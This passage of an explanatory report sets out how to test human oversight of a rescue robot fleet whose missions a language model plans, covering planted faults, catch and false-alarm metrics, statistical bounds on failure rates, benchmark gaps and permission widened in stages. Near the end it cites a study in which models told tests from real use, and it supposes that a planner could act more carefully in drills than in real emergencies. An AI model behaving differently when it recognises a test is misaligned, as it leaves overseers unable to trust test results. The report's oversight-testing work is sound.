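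Local replanning has advantages that don't depend on these percentages. The other 19 robots can carry on while one replans, and that robot can recover even when the planner is off. But a robot can't fix a bad brief by retrying. If rubble blocks a walker's way into bay 10, it might find another route, but if there isn't one, the planner has to send a drone. If three walkers report the same problem within a minute, the fault is probably in something they share, such as the map, and the planner or the operator should check it before a fourth walker tries.

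A fleet could let each robot try twice to recover from a fault on its own before it asks for a new plan, but allow no attempts where a failed one could do permanent damage. The new plan should change the tasks of working robots only if the fault affects them. If the planner is off, the tasks that need it should go on a list for the operator, with blocked bays at the top.

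## Testing the oversight before relying on it

Fault injection tests whether an overseer's read-back, dispatch gate, checkpoints and stop button would catch a mistake in time. A tester causes a known fault on purpose and records what catches it, how long that takes and how many robots act on it first. Waiting for the planner to make a mistake is slower, and during a rescue it's dangerous.

### One fault at each point

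The table gives a plan for the invented plant. The times and robot counts are also invented, and represent targets that the owner would set before the test.

| Fault the tester injects | What should catch it | Time allowed | Robots that may act wrongly first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction: "everyone" could include robots | The read-back, which lists the bays left out | 1 minute, before dispatch | 0 |
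| Wrong assignment: the walker for bay 7 goes to bay 3 | The timed comparison with the authorized goal | 10 minutes | 1 |
| Garbled brief: "bay 9" reaches a walker as "bay 6" | Code that compares the brief received with the plan | 5 seconds | 0 |
| False completion report: tape covers a walker's lens | The image sharpness figure in the report | 1 minute | 2 |
| Lost link: the radio fails at the east end | Each robot's own heartbeat timer | 10 seconds | 4 |
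| Absent operator: nobody answers requests | A timer that calls a deputy | 2 minutes | 0 |
| Tired operator: a request to drop bay 7 arrives late in the shift | A second person who reviews changes of goal | 5 minutes | 1 |

If the read-back misses the ambiguous instruction, the count can go from 0 to 20. In simulation, the tester should therefore let some faults past the first check to see whether any later check catches them.

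Each fault needs an obvious version and a plausible one. A brief for "bay 4#" fails as soon as the software tries to read it, but a brief for the wrong bay looks fine. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues similarly distinguish failures that a retry can fix from actions that succeed but violate the plan, in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests wrong but plausible outputs separately because they raise no ordinary error.

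To test the effect of tiredness, the tester can put the bad request near the end of a two-hour shift. Testing an operator only in the first ten minutes would probably give too good a result. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport X-ray screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted threats after ten minutes, and their performance then declined faster. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, and that little is known about how performance changes over a session.

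### Making sure the fault happened

Injecting a fault doesn't always test the oversight. If the tester tapes over a walking robot's camera lens and sends the robot to an empty bay, its report of "nobody here" is true, so there is no error to catch. The tester needs to put a dummy in the bay so that the report is false.

*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the best model for this part of the plan. They injected faults into 1,600 simulated runs of robot arms handling objects, for example by delaying commands or swapping the objects' roles in the instruction. The requested change took effect every time, but the intended hazard occurred in only 77 percent of the runs. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) requested sensor delays of up to 1.5 seconds for a simulated arm, but the log showed that every delay was 0.5 seconds because the simulator had stored only half a second of history. Anyone who trusted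 the setting would have believed that the arm could cope with a 1.5-second delay when it had been tested with only 0.5 seconds.

Tian and colleagues also paired each run with an exact replay and with a control in which the fault changed nothing. The detector didn't falsely report a safety problem in any of the 1,600 controls, so the violations in the faulty runs weren't just noise.

### What to measure

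An overseer can judge the tests in the plant by five numbers:

- **Share of faults caught:** the faults caught within the time allowed, divided by the faults that took effect.
- **False alarms:** the alarms, refusals and stops in control missions with no fault, per hour.
- **Robots affected:** the number of different robots that act on the fault before something detects it. The worst case matters as well as the average.
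- **Time to a safe state:** the time from the start of the fault until the last affected robot has stopped safely or returned to the right task.
- **Operator requests per hour:** everything the operator has to answer, including false alarms.

The catch rate and the false alarm rate need to be considered together, because a reviewer who rejects every request catches every bad one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble among many harmless signals. If 3 percent of the 240 requests in a two-hour mission are wrong, a check that catches 90 percent of those but also objects to 10 percent of the good ones will raise about 6 real alarms and 23 false ones. An operator who learns that four alarms in five are false may soon stop reading them.

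*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a test of AI supervisors that accounts for this downside. Each supervisor watched 87 runs of an office agent, 62 of which were going to fail, and could replace one irreversible action per run. The score subtracted 5 points for each intervention. It also subtracted the agent's success rate when it restarted from the same step with its original action, so a supervisor got no credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. A fleet's owner can make the same comparison in simulation by repeating each fault with the check switched off.

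The results give reason not to choose a supervisor by how well it explains failures afterwards. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing a finished run but the weakest of the five at preventing a failure live.

### Why task success can hide bad oversight

A mission can succeed even when its oversight fails. In one comparison by Tian and colleagues, 82 runs completed the task despite breaking a safety requirement. In one case, one arm let go of an object before the other was ready to take it. In the plant, a walker might find the worker in bay 11 after crossing solvent it should have avoided. The mission report would record the rescue, and nobody would fix the check that let the walker through.

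A mission can also fail because the oversight worked, so judging by task success alone can make a working check look like a defect. When Joy corrupted the text of a language model's plans, a format check rejected them and the arm stayed still, so task success was 0 percent. A scripted planner scored 100 percent under the same fault because its plans never passed through that text format. Across the other faults, both planners succeeded in 33 of 60 runs.

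Success rates also leave out how much human work went into them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, the first needed 39.2 percent human review and the second 29.6 percent. If those rates applied to the 600 commands in the plant, the first system would send its operator about 58 more requests per mission than the second.

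### How many clean tests are enough?

The dispatch gate in *Physical Agentic AI* blocked all eight planted faults with each robot pair. A perfect score on so few faults leaves a lot of room for doubt. When a check catches all n faults, the lower end of the usual 95 percent range (the Wilson interval) is

n ÷ (n + 1.96²)

For n = 8, that is 8 ÷ 11.84, or 68 percent. A gate that catches only 68 percent of such faults would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.68^8) of catching eight in a row.

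A run of missions without a failure can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If each mission fails independently with probability p, the chance of n missions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the run can't rule out at 95 percent confidence, which is close to 3 ÷ n.

| Independent trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
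|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A team needs about 300 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 473. The team should choose the number in advance and report every attempt, because a team that restarts the count after each failure will eventually get 300 successes in a row with almost any fleet. Restarting is fair only after a real change to the system, and the scenarios that failed before should stay in the test plan.

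The trials must also be independent. Suppose 20 robots complete 15 missions without a mistake. That looks like 300 clean trials, but all 20 robots on a mission share one plan. An approximation from survey statistics gives the number of trials they are worth:

effective trials = missions × robots ÷ (1 + (robots − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) measures how strongly the robots on one mission fail together, from 0 if they fail independently to 1 if they always fail together.

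| ρ | Effective trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 103 | 3% |
| 1 | 15 | 18% |

For a loose gripper, ρ may be close to 0. For a misread instruction it is close to 1, so the sample size is effectively the number of missions. Tian and colleagues similarly estimated their uncertainty from 12 combinations of task and control software instead of treating 1,600 runs as independent. Exact replays don't increase the sample size either. All 1,600 of their replays reproduced the original behaviour, so a replay can help find a bug but gives no new evidence about how often it occurs.

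Testing a person also takes many planted errors. Airports test screeners by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests at one airport and found that a screener's score needed about 100 planted images to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation between screeners' scores came from real differences between them. Reaching 0.8, the reliability they recommend before a score has consequences for anyone, took 214 images on average. If the plant's operator gets 120 requests an hour, with one planted error for every 20, it takes about 17 hours to present 100 planted errors.

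### What current benchmarks leave out

A fleet's owner would prefer to borrow evidence from published tests, but none of the 2026 tests below covers the whole arrangement.

*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of software agents that each see only part of the situation, as robots do. In its 600 cases, two agents answer a question from divided evidence, five find a meeting time without revealing their calendars, or four to eight collect resources on a grid. Structured messages and notes helped a great deal, raising successful scheduling with DeepSeek-v3.2 from 22.5 to 63 percent. That supports giving robots typed briefs instead of free-form sentences, but the scores cover only task performance and messaging overhead. The tests include no supervisor, so a high score doesn't show that a team would follow a supervisor's instructions.

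*HAS-Bench* (2026) adds simulated people to the tests of software agents and measures how often these people intervene and how safe the actions are. *Auto-HSI* (2026) has real operators steer robots with gestures they define themselves.

| Test | Team | Physical robots | Person in charge | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASBench | 2 to 8 software agents | None | None | Task score, message cost |
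| EAST | Simulated robot arms | None | None | Safety violations, task success |
| HAS-Bench | Software agents | None | Simulated | Success, safety, interventions |
| Auto-HSI | 50 simulated robots | 4 in a demonstration | Real | Steering through a maze, scoring goals |
| Chen and colleagues | 40 simulated robots | 8 | Real | Tasks completed, workload |

The search and rescue study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to the invented plant. All ten of its hardware trials succeeded, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26 percent. Its main results also measure success and workload, not the share of planted faults that the three operators caught. MAGMA-Bench uses at most three simulated robots, and OrchestraBench plants faults in a single agent's arithmetic.

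None of these tests combines a language-model planner, a live supervisor and more than ten physical robots. The OFFSET exercise had the commander and the vehicles, but no language-model planner. The Pentagon's challenge may help once its results are public, since, according to Newsroom America, it evaluated technology for tasking, managing and understanding vehicles of different types.

The owner will have to produce most of the evidence that the oversight works, and the largest gap is in evidence about rare harms. Even if MASBench did measure harm, finding none in all 600 cases would still be consistent with a rate of 0.5 percent, or one mission in 200. There is also little evidence about how well people oversee these systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only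 beginning to look at how people oversee AI in their own work.

### Widening permission in stages

It makes sense to give the fleet more freedom only as the evidence supports it. The thresholds below are invented but follow from the arithmetic above.

| Stage | What the robots may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 20 simulated robots | Anything | 300 independent missions in which no planted fault gets past every check |
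| 3 robots in a training building | Search and carry, with someone beside them holding a stop switch | 60 clean fault tests, with detection times close to the simulated ones |
| 20 robots in full drills | Search, with a person authorizing each irreversible action | 20 clean drills, and operators who meet the targets late in a shift |
| Real emergencies | The same as in the drills | A review of the log after every mission |

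Software can run the 300 simulated missions overnight with a simulated operator, while planted errors test the real operators separately. The physical stages are too small to establish a low failure rate, so they mainly test whether the simulation was accurate. If walkers stop 10 seconds after losing the link in simulation but take 40 seconds in the training building, the 300 clean missions are weak evidence of how the walkers handle a lost link.

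A fleet of 20 robots also has problems that don't appear with three, such as blocked doorways, crowded radio channels and a queue of requests. The full drills therefore still require a person to authorize irreversible actions, even if the smaller trials went perfectly. The owner should grant permission separately for each type of action, so a fleet that has qualified to search without asking must still ask before forcing doors.

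Some changes make earlier evidence out of date, and the fleet should then go back a stage or more:

| What happened | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| A new planner model or a rewritten prompt | Simulation |
| A new type of robot or a new skill | Simulation, for the missions that use it |
| More robots than in any earlier test | Simulation at the new size |
| A new operator or a redesigned screen | Full drills |
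| A fault reached more robots than its target allowed | The earliest stage that can reproduce it |
| A real mission produced a fault that nobody had planned for | Simulation, with that fault added |

The team should restart the count of clean missions when it switches to a new model, even one that scores better on every benchmark, because the first 300 are evidence about the old model's mistakes. It can keep its evidence about the radios, the brakes and the robots' stop routines. The team can test the new model on the same schedule of faults as the old one, much as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* uses the same fault schedules for the methods it compares, so that a difference in results is less likely to come from luck. If an outside company hosts the planner, the owner needs either a fixed version or a contract that requires the company to give notice before changing the planner.

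### Drills and real emergencies

Drills may not resemble a real emergency, because the operator expects faults. Real faults are rarer, which makes them easier to miss. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reported that people watching simulated surveillance video missed about 45 percent of threats when only two appeared in two hours. A drill with a fault every ten minutes would not show how often an operator misses rare ones.

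The planner may also be able to tell a drill from a real emergency. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of the closed developers did best. The study didn't measure whether models behave differently when they recognize a test, and its records came from chats and coding sessions. Still, a planner that recognizes a drill could be more careful in it than in a real emergency.

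The best evidence on how much artificial tests distort people's results comes from the airport research. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on planted images with their results in covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did well on the images also tended to do well in the covert tests, but the average detection rate for real items was only 79 percent, lower than for the planted images. The artificial look of some planted images seems to explain little of this gap. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimated that removing the most revealing flaw, a weapon lying at an odd angle to everything around it, would raise the share of missed images only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

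Drill scores are probably too high, as the objection says, but testing is still useful because comparing them can show which operator, screen or planner is better.

The owner can narrow the gap by occasionally inserting faults during routine inspections of undamaged plants, without warning the operator, and with the dispatch gate set to block any inserted command. Spreading the faults over months keeps them rare while the number of tests grows. Replaying inputs from real missions would also give the planner fewer signs that it is in a test. Neither method can reproduce an explosion that nobody foresaw, so actions that could kill someone should still require the person's authorization, even after a clean record.
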